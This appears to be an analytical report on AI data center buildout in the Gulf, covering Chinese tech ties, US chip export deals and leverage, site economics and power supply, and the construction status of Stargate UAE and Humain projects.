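Chinese companies have been building the Gulf's digital infrastructure for nearly a decade. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) says that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centers, powered telecom networks and sold AI governance tools across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. It also describes China's influence in smart-city projects such as NEOM, the new city Saudi Arabia is building. The table adds examples, several from Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency.

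| Chinese company | Activity | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | AI data center in Riyadh, opened in September 2023 | Saudi Arabia |
| Huawei | Equipment in the 5G network of STC, a Saudi telecom company | Saudi Arabia |
| Huawei | AI and cloud courses in degree programs at Zayed University | UAE |
| BytePlus, part of ByteDance | Public cloud in Riyadh with the telecom company Mobily, announced in September 2026 | Saudi Arabia |
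| MiniMax | Development of humain-m3 | Saudi Arabia |
| Baidu | Driverless taxis in Dubai since April 2026 | UAE |

Most of these activities need little AI compute. BytePlus and Mobily plan to invest just over $150 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 4 MW of new data center, or about 6 MW if they spent it all on servers and networking for existing buildings. The first phase of Stargate UAE is at least 30 times as large.

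Even so, 6 MW of GB300 racks would provide about 7,600 H100e, ten times what the November 2026 rule lets a data center provide to Chinese companies without a license. BytePlus could instead use Chinese or less powerful chips, and a cloud for games and video may not need many AI chips.

Telecom networks give China a more durable role. A phone company can keep its 5G equipment for many years, and replacing it is expensive and disruptive. Huawei is still part of Saudi Arabia's network, although the United States has pressed the kingdom about the company's role there since 2019.

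### Political alignment

The UAE has done the most to show that it sides with Washington. In May 2026 its ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, said, "The UAE is all in on American tech, we are not hedging." Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials check its chip clusters for misuse. Both statements appear in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*. If G42 has built this system, Washington can see far more of the company's activity than the published export rules require.

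But the ambassador was exaggerating. The UAE has sided with the United States on chips, but not on models or investments. G42 sold its stake in ByteDance, but the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another state fund, bought into MiniMax when it went public in Hong Kong. Abu Dhabi is also investing outside the United States and China. MGX has invested in the French AI developer Mistral, and the UAE has promised $35 billion to $59 billion for data centers in France.

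Saudi Arabia has kept its Chinese partners more openly. The MiniMax and BytePlus announcements came ten months after Humain's first large chip authorization. ByteDance and Tencent both announced investments at a Riyadh technology conference that September, according to *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026). Microsoft demanded that G42 break with Huawei, but US approval for Humain's chips apparently came with no such demand. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether Washington is unwilling to press Riyadh as hard or considers the Saudi relationship too important.

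The war with Iran also made close ties to Washington look riskier. Joseph Farsakh notes in the CSIS analysis that Iran attacked the UAE, which had aligned itself most explicitly with the United States and Israel, more fiercely than the more cautious Gulf states. He expects Gulf governments to seek more independence without moving their technology investments elsewhere. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* likewise says that Gulf governments do not intend to cut their technological ties with China permanently.

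The Gulf states also do not act as a group. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are building competing data centers and negotiating separately for chips. If they bargained together, as oil exporters sometimes do, they might get better terms. For now, each depends on Washington separately, so "bloc" is a poor description of the arrangement.

### Who can pressure whom once the chips are installed

A chip that has reached Abu Dhabi keeps working if Washington refuses to send another, but it becomes less important as the rest of the world adds newer ones. Suppose a Gulf fleet with 2 percent of the world's AI compute receives no more chips, while world compute grows 2.5 times a year:

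share after t years = 2% ÷ 2.5ᵗ

The fleet's share of world compute falls to 0.8 percent after one year (40 percent of its original share) and 0.32 percent after two (16 percent), halving about every nine months. If world compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the fleet would keep 67 percent of its original share after one year and 44 percent after two.

If 5 percent of chips also failed each year and the operator could not replace them, the fleet in the first example would keep 38 percent and 14 percent of its share. The operator could delay the losses by repairing some machines with parts from others.

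Withholding new chips would most hurt companies that want to train frontier models, because they would fall behind. A bank could keep using its existing chips to answer customers' questions for years. The threat to withhold chips therefore gives Washington strong leverage over the Gulf's ambition to lead in AI but little over its everyday use of AI.

| Means of pressure | Who has it | How soon it hurts | Main weakness |
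|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips or removing approved status | US | Over one to two years | American tenants may lose capacity too |
| Refusing parts, repairs and software updates | US | Over months | Installed machines go on working for a time |
| Stopping American-run cloud services | US | Within hours or days | Works only where American companies run the service |
| Cutting off American models | US | At once | Customers can switch to open-weight models |
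| Cutting power or closing the site | Host | At once | Frightens other tenants and investors |
| Withholding investment | Host | At the next funding round | AI companies may find other investors |
| Seizing the machines | Host | At once | Would probably end American supply and support |

Each side would hurt itself by using its strongest leverage. If Washington stopped all chips for Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose planned capacity as well. Washington can more easily threaten to block the chips that Gulf companies buy for their own use.

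Gulf investors cannot easily take back money they have already put into a private company, so they can only withhold future investment, which could be large. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala, $6 billion from Kuwait's fund and $4 billion from Qatar's.

Just Security raises the possibility that a Gulf state might try to seize the chips if AI became so important that the state felt it had to control them. In ordinary times this would be foolish, because the government would gain one set of aging chips and lose access to newer ones, along with most of its foreign tenants. But the threat of withholding future chips would deter a government less if it believed that the next year of AI development would be decisive, because it would then care more about computing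 it could use immediately than about deliveries in 2030.

Seizing the machines would not necessarily give the government a working American model. Good encryption could make the weights unreadable, and the company could cut the site off from its other systems. The government could still run open-weight models on the chips.

The host also gains bargaining power as a site grows. Before the first chips arrive, Washington can refuse to allow their export, and the host has only land and money to offer. Once an American AI company does much of its work in Abu Dhabi, the host can threaten computing capacity that the company would need a year or more to replace. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* recognizes this risk of American dependence on infrastructure abroad.

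### The argument over putting frontier compute in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the United States should win the market while its chips have no serious rival. Patel and colleagues say this would win over Huawei's potential customers before Huawei could export enough chips to supply them. The Middle East Institute report says the United States has a "critical window to lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem" and that Gulf data centers could spread American technology to Africa and South Asia. War on the Rocks argues that whoever moves first will set the standards.

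Patel and colleagues expect Gulf investment to pay for AI data centers in the United States as well as in the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Gulf funds can wait decades for a return and will not abandon AI because of a few drone strikes. In his view, the region kept its advantages in capital, energy and location through the war.

Two Carnegie Endowment fellows published the best-known case against large exports, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2025), a week before the May 2025 deals. They warned against placing "the most important technology of the 21st century" in the hands of autocratic governments with growing ties to China. They feared that the United States would come to depend on Gulf compute as it once depended on Gulf oil. They also argued that chips sold to the Gulf would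 be unavailable to American companies, which could find energy at home or in allied countries such as Canada and Norway.

They would have allowed some sales. American companies could have built some data centers with local partners, but would have had to keep their largest and most advanced operations out of the Gulf. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, Gulf governments would have stopped investing in Chinese AI and chip companies and let American officials verify how their data centers were used.

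Supporters and critics of US chip sales agree that China could not supply the Gulf on a large scale in 2025. Supporters wanted to sell quickly before China caught up, while critics thought Washington could take its time and demand more. Huawei's tiny offers that year support the critics, though Washington's advantage may not last.

Supporters are less convincing when they say that American chips will lock the Gulf into a complete American system. Customers must replace their chips every few years and can reconsider the supplier each time. They can reconsider their AI models much sooner, as Humain did when it chose the Chinese company MiniMax. The chip sales keep Huawei out of the largest data centers, but Chinese companies can still make money from the software that runs there.

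The critics' argument about chip supply applies mainly to chips that Gulf companies keep. Under the reported UAE quota, American companies would get 400,000 of every 500,000 chips. Microsoft has the same amount of computing whether it installs its share in Abu Dhabi or Texas. The other 100,000, which would go to G42, could reduce the supply for American buyers if those buyers lack chips rather than electricity or finished buildings.

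The critics' fear of dependence becomes more serious as the sites grow. An American AI company could survive losing a data center with 5 percent of its computing, but losing one with a third would be a crisis. An unnamed US official, quoted by Just Security, said the G42 deal could mean that the most powerful AI training facility in 2029 would be in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to prevent exactly that situation. The Middle East Institute report, which favors the deals, also says relying exclusively on foreign partners would be an unacceptable risk.

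Supporters have said less about what Gulf governments might do with their own chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worry about surveillance and cyberattacks, and accuse both Saudi Arabia and the UAE of spying on Americans. Screening out Chinese customers would not prevent such uses. The July 2026 rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a license. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed concerns about the Gulf deals as "naïve", according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, but OpenAI expects to be Stargate UAE's main user.

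Washington has since obtained some of what the critics wanted. American companies are due to get most of the chips, and G42 has promised to let US officials monitor its clusters. But G42 can now buy Nvidia's newest chips rather than being kept a generation behind, and an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested in the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Saudi Arabia has added Chinese AI partners since its chip deal, so there, at least, access to American chips has not ended the hedging between the United States and China that the critics warned about.

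## Why companies build AI data centers in the Gulf

Companies choose where to build data centers, though their options depend partly on whether governments approve chip sales. A company comparing Abu Dhabi with Texas has to consider how soon it could switch the computers on, what its capital would cost, what it would pay for electricity and cooling, and whether it could get the chips. Speed usually matters most, and electricity prices matter much less than the Gulf's reputation for cheap energy suggests.

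### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in each of ten countries. The UAE is the only Gulf state among them, so the results may not hold for Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Two of its three authors argued against large chip exports to the Gulf in 2025, which makes the paper's favorable result for the UAE more credible.

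For each country, the model estimates spending on equipment, construction, on-site generators, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It then adds the opening date and 12 years of revenue. The authors assume that a company can at first rent out each Nvidia GB200 chip for $10 an hour, that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. A full site would initially earn nearly $200 million a month. The result is a "life cycle value":

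life cycle value = sum of (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06ᵗ) + 8 × average yearly earnings ÷ 1.06ᵀ

The 6 percent is an estimate of what big technology companies pay for capital after inflation. T is the year the 12 years of operation end, and the last term is roughly what a buyer would then pay for the business. By this calculation, a US site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if conditions got worse.

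| Change to a 100 MW data center in the US | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate, compared with a cool one such as Finland's | $60 million |

A one-year delay reduces the site's value by over 5 percent. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result, since at a 6 percent cost of capital, money that arrives a year later is worth 5.7 percent less (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06). The loss therefore depends heavily on the cost of capital, and at 10 percent it would be about 9 percent. An AI developer could lose more than the model shows, because its rivals would be training better AI models while it waited.

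### Why the UAE comes first

The UAE ranks first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the order mainly to time to power, which they measure from project approval to the first running chips. They estimate 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany.

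Speed explains Germany's position better than it explains the UAE's lead over the United States. In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, so a two-month difference should be worth about $120 million, or 1.2 percent, which is a third of the UAE's lead. The rest must come from other inputs, such as taxes and construction costs.

The two-month gap is also well within the margin of error. The US estimate is the average of two figures, 18 months for sites with their own generators and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. The American projects in the sample averaged 13 and 25 months. The estimate adds five months to each because grid queues are getting longer and the sample may favor unusually fast projects.

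According to the notes to the Carnegie paper, the UAE estimate rests largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which is still unfinished. The partners announced that project in May 2025, so it would match the 22-month estimate if it started running by March 2027. This is still possible, since the first two buildings are now being commissioned. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got power to its first phase in 13 months. Building in Abu Dhabi is probably about as fast as in the friendlier American states and much faster than in most of Europe.

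The ranking does not account for the war with Iran. In the study's short-war scenario, a six-month delay and higher costs put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States. In the long-war scenario, the UAE drops to sixth place. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the government is already rethinking the 5 GW campus.

### How Abu Dhabi gets power to a site

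Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while a large project in the United States may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Abu Dhabi's utility Ewec buys the emirate's electricity from generating companies, and Taqa, a state-controlled energy company, builds plants and power lines. With the renewable energy company Masdar, they plan to invest about 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) in energy supply, according to Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE's AI strategy and net zero goals*.

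One of their projects is the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant, which will cost $980 million and open in 2027, according to MEES, an energy newsletter. It will supply data centers and back up a solar project due the same year. The solar project needs 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver 1 GW day and night. An Ewec manager told The National (2025) that the gas plant provides "transitional capacity" while the grid takes on more clean energy.

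A developer can also avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site. AIGazine, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Stargate UAE will have four 340 MW gas turbines. Turbines produce less power in hot air because it is thinner, so the four would deliver about 1 GW in the desert instead of 1.3 GW. Epoch AI expects the finished site to need 1.4 GW, including cooling. If both figures are right, Stargate UAE will need up to 400 MW from the grid on the hottest days.

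Fuel is a minor cost in the Carnegie model. Doubling the price of natural gas takes only $20 million off the value of a US site that uses on-site turbines until it connects to the grid. Turbine supply is a bigger obstacle, since large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Gulf buyers have to compete with American data centers for them.

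The grid is a more serious limit on the region's largest plans. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) reports that UAE data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025, or 2 percent of the country's electricity, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects just over 6 TWh by 2030. But a single gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so that forecast is too low to include even Stargate UAE at full capacity. The planned 5 GW campus would use almost 44 TWh, a quarter of all the electricity the UAE used in 2025. Abu Dhabi can connect one big site quickly, but that doesn't mean it can connect ten. The Gulf countries generated a little over 800 TWh in 2023, compared with 4,300 TWh in the United States.

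### Cheap electricity and expensive heat

The best-documented Gulf price comes from the solar and battery project. MEED's *Unlocking AI's carbon conundrum* (2025) puts it at about $60 per megawatt-hour, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the United States, the Carnegie model assumes 7.5 cents. Neither is an actual data center's bill, but they allow a rough comparison for a site that draws 1 GW all year:

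8.76 billion kWh × $0.060 = $526 million

8.76 billion kWh × $0.075 = $657 million

The Abu Dhabi site saves $131 million a year on electricity, about 0.35 percent of the $38 billion it costs to build and equip a gigawatt. At the rental prices in the Carnegie model, the site would earn that much in two days. Even paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9 would save only $350 million a year, less than 1 percent of the capital cost. Electricity matters more in a comparison with the United Kingdom, where industrial prices are about three times the American level and a gigawatt would cost an extra $1.3 billion a year to power.

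Cooling could use up most of the Gulf's saving on electricity. The Carnegie model adds 15 percent to the computers' electricity use for cooling and other overhead in the United States. Epoch AI assumes 40 percent for operators other than the hyperscalers. At that rate, the yearly electricity bill for 1 GW of computers in Abu Dhabi would be $736 million, against $756 million in the United States. Epoch AI's figure is for peak conditions, though, and a Gulf site should have lower overhead in winter, so the true saving is probably between $20 million and $150 million a year.

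Water is scarce in the Gulf, but data centers can use desalinated seawater for cooling. A site that removed a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would need about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day. Desalination takes roughly 4 kWh per cubic meter, so producing that much water would take about 6 MW of continuous power, less than 1 percent of what the site uses. Operators can also cool with fans and closed pipes, which saves water but takes more electricity in summer. The main utilities in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already plan water and electricity together, as Chambers notes, so they can weigh water savings against the extra electricity.

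### Capital and chips

An extra percentage point of interest on $38 billion adds $380 million a year, as much as paying 4.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Cheap capital is therefore worth more to a data center than cheap power. Gulf state funds, which can wait longer for returns, can pay for a site so that the American tenant doesn't have to. The Carnegie model leaves out this advantage because it assumes a rich technology company builds the data center out of its own profits.

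Gulf money is also limited. In September 2026, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain wants to build more than 6 GW of data center capacity, which would cost about $230 billion at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt.

The Gulf's advantages depend on export approval for the chips, and late approval can cost as much as a late power connection. G42 and Humain waited about six months between the deals of May 2025 and their first large authorizations. By the model's US figures, a six-month delay costs $353 million for every 100 MW, but only if the building is ready except for the chips. Companies usually install the chips last, so they can apply for approval during construction.

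### Users, staff and suitable work

Light in an optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to go from Frankfurt to Abu Dhabi and back, and about 110 from New York. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect distance to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. They also point out that some countries require companies to process certain data within their borders, which no Gulf site can do for a European or Asian customer.

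The Gulf is well placed to run AI models for the Middle East and much of Europe and Africa. It is especially suited to government work and Arabic services, because the data can stay in the country. It is equally suited to long jobs that don't need quick responses, such as an AI agent that spends hours writing software. Training doesn't depend on nearby users either, so the main argument against doing it in the Gulf is the risk of model theft.

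No leading AI developer has announced that it trained a frontier model in the Gulf. Stargate UAE, the obvious place to do it, was not yet running in late November 2026. Converge Digest lists the site's purposes as fast responses for users, scientific discovery and applications in industries such as energy and health care. The first 200 MW would be small for frontier training, since the largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked had reached about 1 GW by March 2026. The full site would be large enough if OpenAI chose to train frontier models there.

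A finished data center needs few staff, but building one takes many specialists, including grid engineers, construction managers and electricians. The Gulf recruits many of them abroad, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the war may make this harder and more expensive. They also see a possible shortage of data center engineers in the United States.

### Opposition in the United States

American companies can no longer count on building quickly at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Most Republicans and nearly 70 percent of Democrats opposed new data centers in their communities.

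Voters have since favored limits on data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures across 13 states, according to *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026). Several House Republicans also lost their seats to Democrats who campaigned on AI.

Developers have so far avoided much of this opposition by choosing friendlier states, but those states also face slow grid connections and a shortage of transformers. In 2023, connecting a new power source to the US grid took an average of five years. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large transformers that year, and AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could make the shortage worse. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the House still has to approve it.

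In the Carnegie model, an extra year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. American opposition to data centers therefore helps the Gulf's democratic competitors as well as the Gulf itself. AGSI describes Silicon Valley as exploring sites abroad, but that is far short of moving its main projects there. According to Bragg, almost 3,000 US data centers were planned or under construction in December 2025. A company that loses a vote in one county can often try another.

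### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

President Trump supports building data centers in the United States. In August 2026 he argued that they would make communities "successful and rich", according to ABC News' *Let Data Reign* (2026). On November 20 he threatened American companies that build them abroad.

Trump made the threat at a White House press conference. He said that the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, but contradicted himself within a few sentences, saying "If they do that, they can" and promising "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His stated reason was that "China will take all of them". His only example was a project in Finland, which he said he would not allow. He didn't name the company, but Google had announced a €13 billion investment there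 in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) reports that Trump did not explain how he would enforce his November 20 threat and admitted he had not yet told his own officials about it. The government took no action that day. A White House summary repeated his remarks, but Stan found no policy in any of the day's releases. Bragg adds that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to.

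The threat also clashes with his administration's Gulf policy. Three days later, the Commerce Department announced its deal with Qatar, which reserves 200,000 chips for data centers run by American companies. Few of those companies would want their share of the chips if they had to pay a punitive tax for building in Qatar.

The effect of Trump's threatened tax would depend largely on what counts as building a data center. Khazna, an Emirati company, is developing Stargate UAE, and Microsoft is also expanding in the UAE through Khazna. A tax on American users would hit both projects, but a tax on American owners might miss them. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, is more hopeful, arguing that uncertainty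 about US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

Even a moderate tax could change the ranking. The UAE's 3.5 percent lead is worth about $350 million for a 100 MW site, so a one-time tax of around 9 percent on the cost of building and equipping the site would eliminate the lead. A company could lose as much by delaying its decision six months to see whether Trump was serious.

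## What has been built and what has only been announced

By early December 2026, the Gulf had three large finished AI data center buildings, all in the UAE. Khazna, the data center company that belongs to G42 and MGX, built them to supply 300 MW of IT power together. It was still testing two of them and preparing to hand over the third. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 7 GW in total, so the finished buildings are about 4 percent of what is planned. The new capacity known to be running AI chips is far smaller.

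### Stargate UAE

The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for 5 GW of data centers in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within that plan, and its first phase is two 100 MW buildings. News reports often confuse the three, which can make the project look up to 25 times as far along as it is. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that G42 would lead the American and Emirati consortium behind the campus. G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

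Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in June 2025. By that December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to The National (2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also runs Mubadala, said then that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* put the date at the end of the year instead. On December 8, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that both buildings were complete.

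The first phase is probably not running yet. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna has begun commissioning, the stage in which engineers test the power supply, cooling and backup systems before customers rely on them. A data center can open hall by hall, so OpenAI may get some computing capacity before all 200 MW is available. That also depends on the chips, and the companies have not disclosed how many of the roughly 100,000 GPUs are in place.

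All the recent news of progress comes from Khazna and G42. Epoch AI's latest listed satellite image of the site, dated November 16, 2025, shows two partly finished buildings. Epoch AI compared them with Khazna's similar building in Ajman, judged that they were three to six months behind it but moving faster, and predicted that both would be operational by December 1, 2026. The forecast was close. Khazna finished construction at about that time, but the buildings were entering tests rather than operating.

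Epoch AI's forecast for the whole cluster now looks too early. It projects that Stargate UAE will reach 1 GW in January 2028, with about 2.02 million H100e and a capital cost of $37.9 billion (Reuters gives the cost as $30 billion). That would take eight more 100 MW buildings. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, work on all eight started in December 2025 and took a year and a half, as it did for the first two. The January 2028 estimate allows about seven more months for staggered starts. But Telecompaper reported in December 2026 that mobilization for the next phase was only then getting underway. If the next phase means those eight buildings, Epoch AI's reasoning gives a later date:

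December 2026 + 18 months of construction = June 2028

June 2028 + 7 months for staggered starts = January 2029

G42's schedule is similar. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that in October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, or by late 2028. The cluster could be ready sooner if Khazna started some of the buildings during 2026, and a new satellite image would show whether it did.

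The other 4 GW of the campus has no announced users. In 2025 G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company was in "deep discussions" about it with other American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The war with Iran has since put the plan for a single campus in doubt. Four people told Reuters in September 2026 that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, though Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a new master plan. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The UAE may still build 5 GW in total, but most of it has no settled location or customer.

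### The UAE's other sites

Khazna's data center in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai, shows that even projects smaller than a gigawatt can fall far behind schedule. The company announced it in October 2024 as the largest single-building data center in the UAE (Alnaqbi, 2025, *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center*). It has 20 halls of 5 MW each (S&P Global, 2025). Khazna said it would finish within 15 months, which would be January 2026 counting from the announcement. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* puts the deadline around the third quarter of 2025, because construction had already begun. Khazna was preparing to hand over the building in December 2026, between 11 and 15 months late.

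If the customer fills the building with GB300s, it will hold about 50,000 of them, or 126,000 H100e. The customer's identity is less clear. Blackridge Research, a market research company, treats the partnership between Microsoft and G42 as the basis of the project, but that does not show that Microsoft has rented the building.

Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025 that they would add 200 MW of data center capacity across the UAE through Khazna. If Microsoft uses the Ajman building, half of the 200 MW is the 100 MW Khazna announced a year earlier, and adding the two announcements would count it twice.

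Khazna operates 30 data centers in the UAE and has broken ground on two more in Abu Dhabi, Data Center Dynamics reports. Khazna calls its Ajman data center the region's first optimized for AI, which implies that it designed the older ones mainly for other work. Amazon's data centers in the UAE may also have been designed mainly for other work, since the company has long used them to sell general cloud services. Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers there in March 2026, and its services in the region were still disrupted that September.

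Companies are still announcing new projects. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (December 7, 2026) reported that the Emirati company Centix Global AI had signed a framework agreement for a campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later contracts, so the project is at a very early stage.

### Saudi Arabia

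Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). According to official figures, all Saudi data centers, for every kind of computing, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain alone plans to build about four times that 2026 total in under five years.

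So far Humain runs a small AI cloud on Nvidia B300 chips, which are closely related to the GB300. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain puts the cluster's utilization above 90 percent, which Middle East AI News takes as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. That figure shows that Humain can fill a small cluster, partly with government work, but it is weak evidence that the company could fill one a hundred times the size.

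In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 MW and about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* gives the details, most of them from The National:

| Part of the October 2026 plan | Power | GPUs | User | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 systems | 14 MW | about 6,000 | Not specified | Deployment from late 2026 |
| Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation | 50 MW | about 21,000 for both Vera Rubin parts | Unnamed US customer | June 2027 |
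| Vera Rubin systems | 20 MW | Included above | Humain's own cloud | July or August 2027 |

Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain expects its cloud to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027, which is close to the sum of the 14 MW of B300 systems and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems. The cluster now in use is therefore probably no larger than 14 MW, or roughly 15,000 H100 equivalents.

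The October plan covers 4.5 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain said in November 2025 it would deploy. That number was a maximum and included American sites, which Humain had added to an earlier plan for Saudi Arabia alone, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain did not specify in October whether the 84 MW counted toward its earlier targets or added to them. If everything opens on time, Humain will still have to add 1.8 GW between August 2027 and the end of 2030 to meet its goal, not counting any systems by other chipmakers. That is about 530 MW a year, more than two and a half times the first phase of Stargate UAE.

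Even the 27,000 chips may need a new US license. The November 2025 authorization allowed Humain the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and the 6,000 B300s would leave about 29,000 of that allowance. If the US government counts by computing power, the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would fit only if each counted as less than 1.4 GB300s, which is unlikely for a new generation. But the American customer might have its own license, and the government may have approved more chips for Humain without announcing it.

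Fortune (2025) values Humain's agreement with AMD at $10 billion and puts Humain's partnership with Qualcomm at 200 MW. Adding the 500 MW each that Humain plans with AMD and NVIDIA brings the total to 1.2 GW. These agreements cover the machines that would go into Humain's data centers, so the 1.2 GW is presumably part of the 1.9 GW target.

### The Saudi construction sites

The largest Saudi site with reported construction is at Oxagon, the industrial zone of Neom on the Red Sea coast. Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data center company, have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September. DataVolt hopes to build its $1 billion data center at Neom faster than usual and sell computing to customers abroad, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute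 from NEOM*. In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that Nebius, a Dutch company, had become the first customer for Humain's campus. Nebius rents out AI computing, so the final users could be anywhere.

MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported in October that Humain had invited bids to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh called Al-Saad, with an option to double it. The contract should be worth about $1 billion, so it probably doesn't include the chips. Epoch AI's general estimate implies a similar figure, $1.2 billion, for the land, building and utilities of a 100 MW site. If Humain signs the contract in early 2027 and the builder is as fast as Khazna was in Abu Dhabi, Al-Saad will open in the second half of 2028.

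The 500 MW data center for xAI is harder to trace. Humain and xAI announced it in November 2025 as xAI's first major deployment outside the United States. The projects Humain moved forward in the autumn of 2026 have either other users or no named user. xAI could be the unnamed American customer for 50 MW, but even then the other 450 MW would only have been announced.

Humain announced the same 18,000 GB300 chips twice, first with Nvidia in May and later with xAI as its partner. They would fill 250 racks and draw about 35 MW, or 7 percent of the power planned for the xAI site.

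Amazon's plan from the same week is to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. The GPUs would need roughly 300 MW if they were GB300s.

Humain's borrowing suggests that it expects to install less in the near term than it has announced. In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into two loans. One, of up to $293 million, is for GPUs that would use about 25 MW. At Epoch AI's rate, servers and networking for 25 MW cost $650 million, so Humain would have to find more than half of that elsewhere. The other loan, of up to $373 million, is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW.

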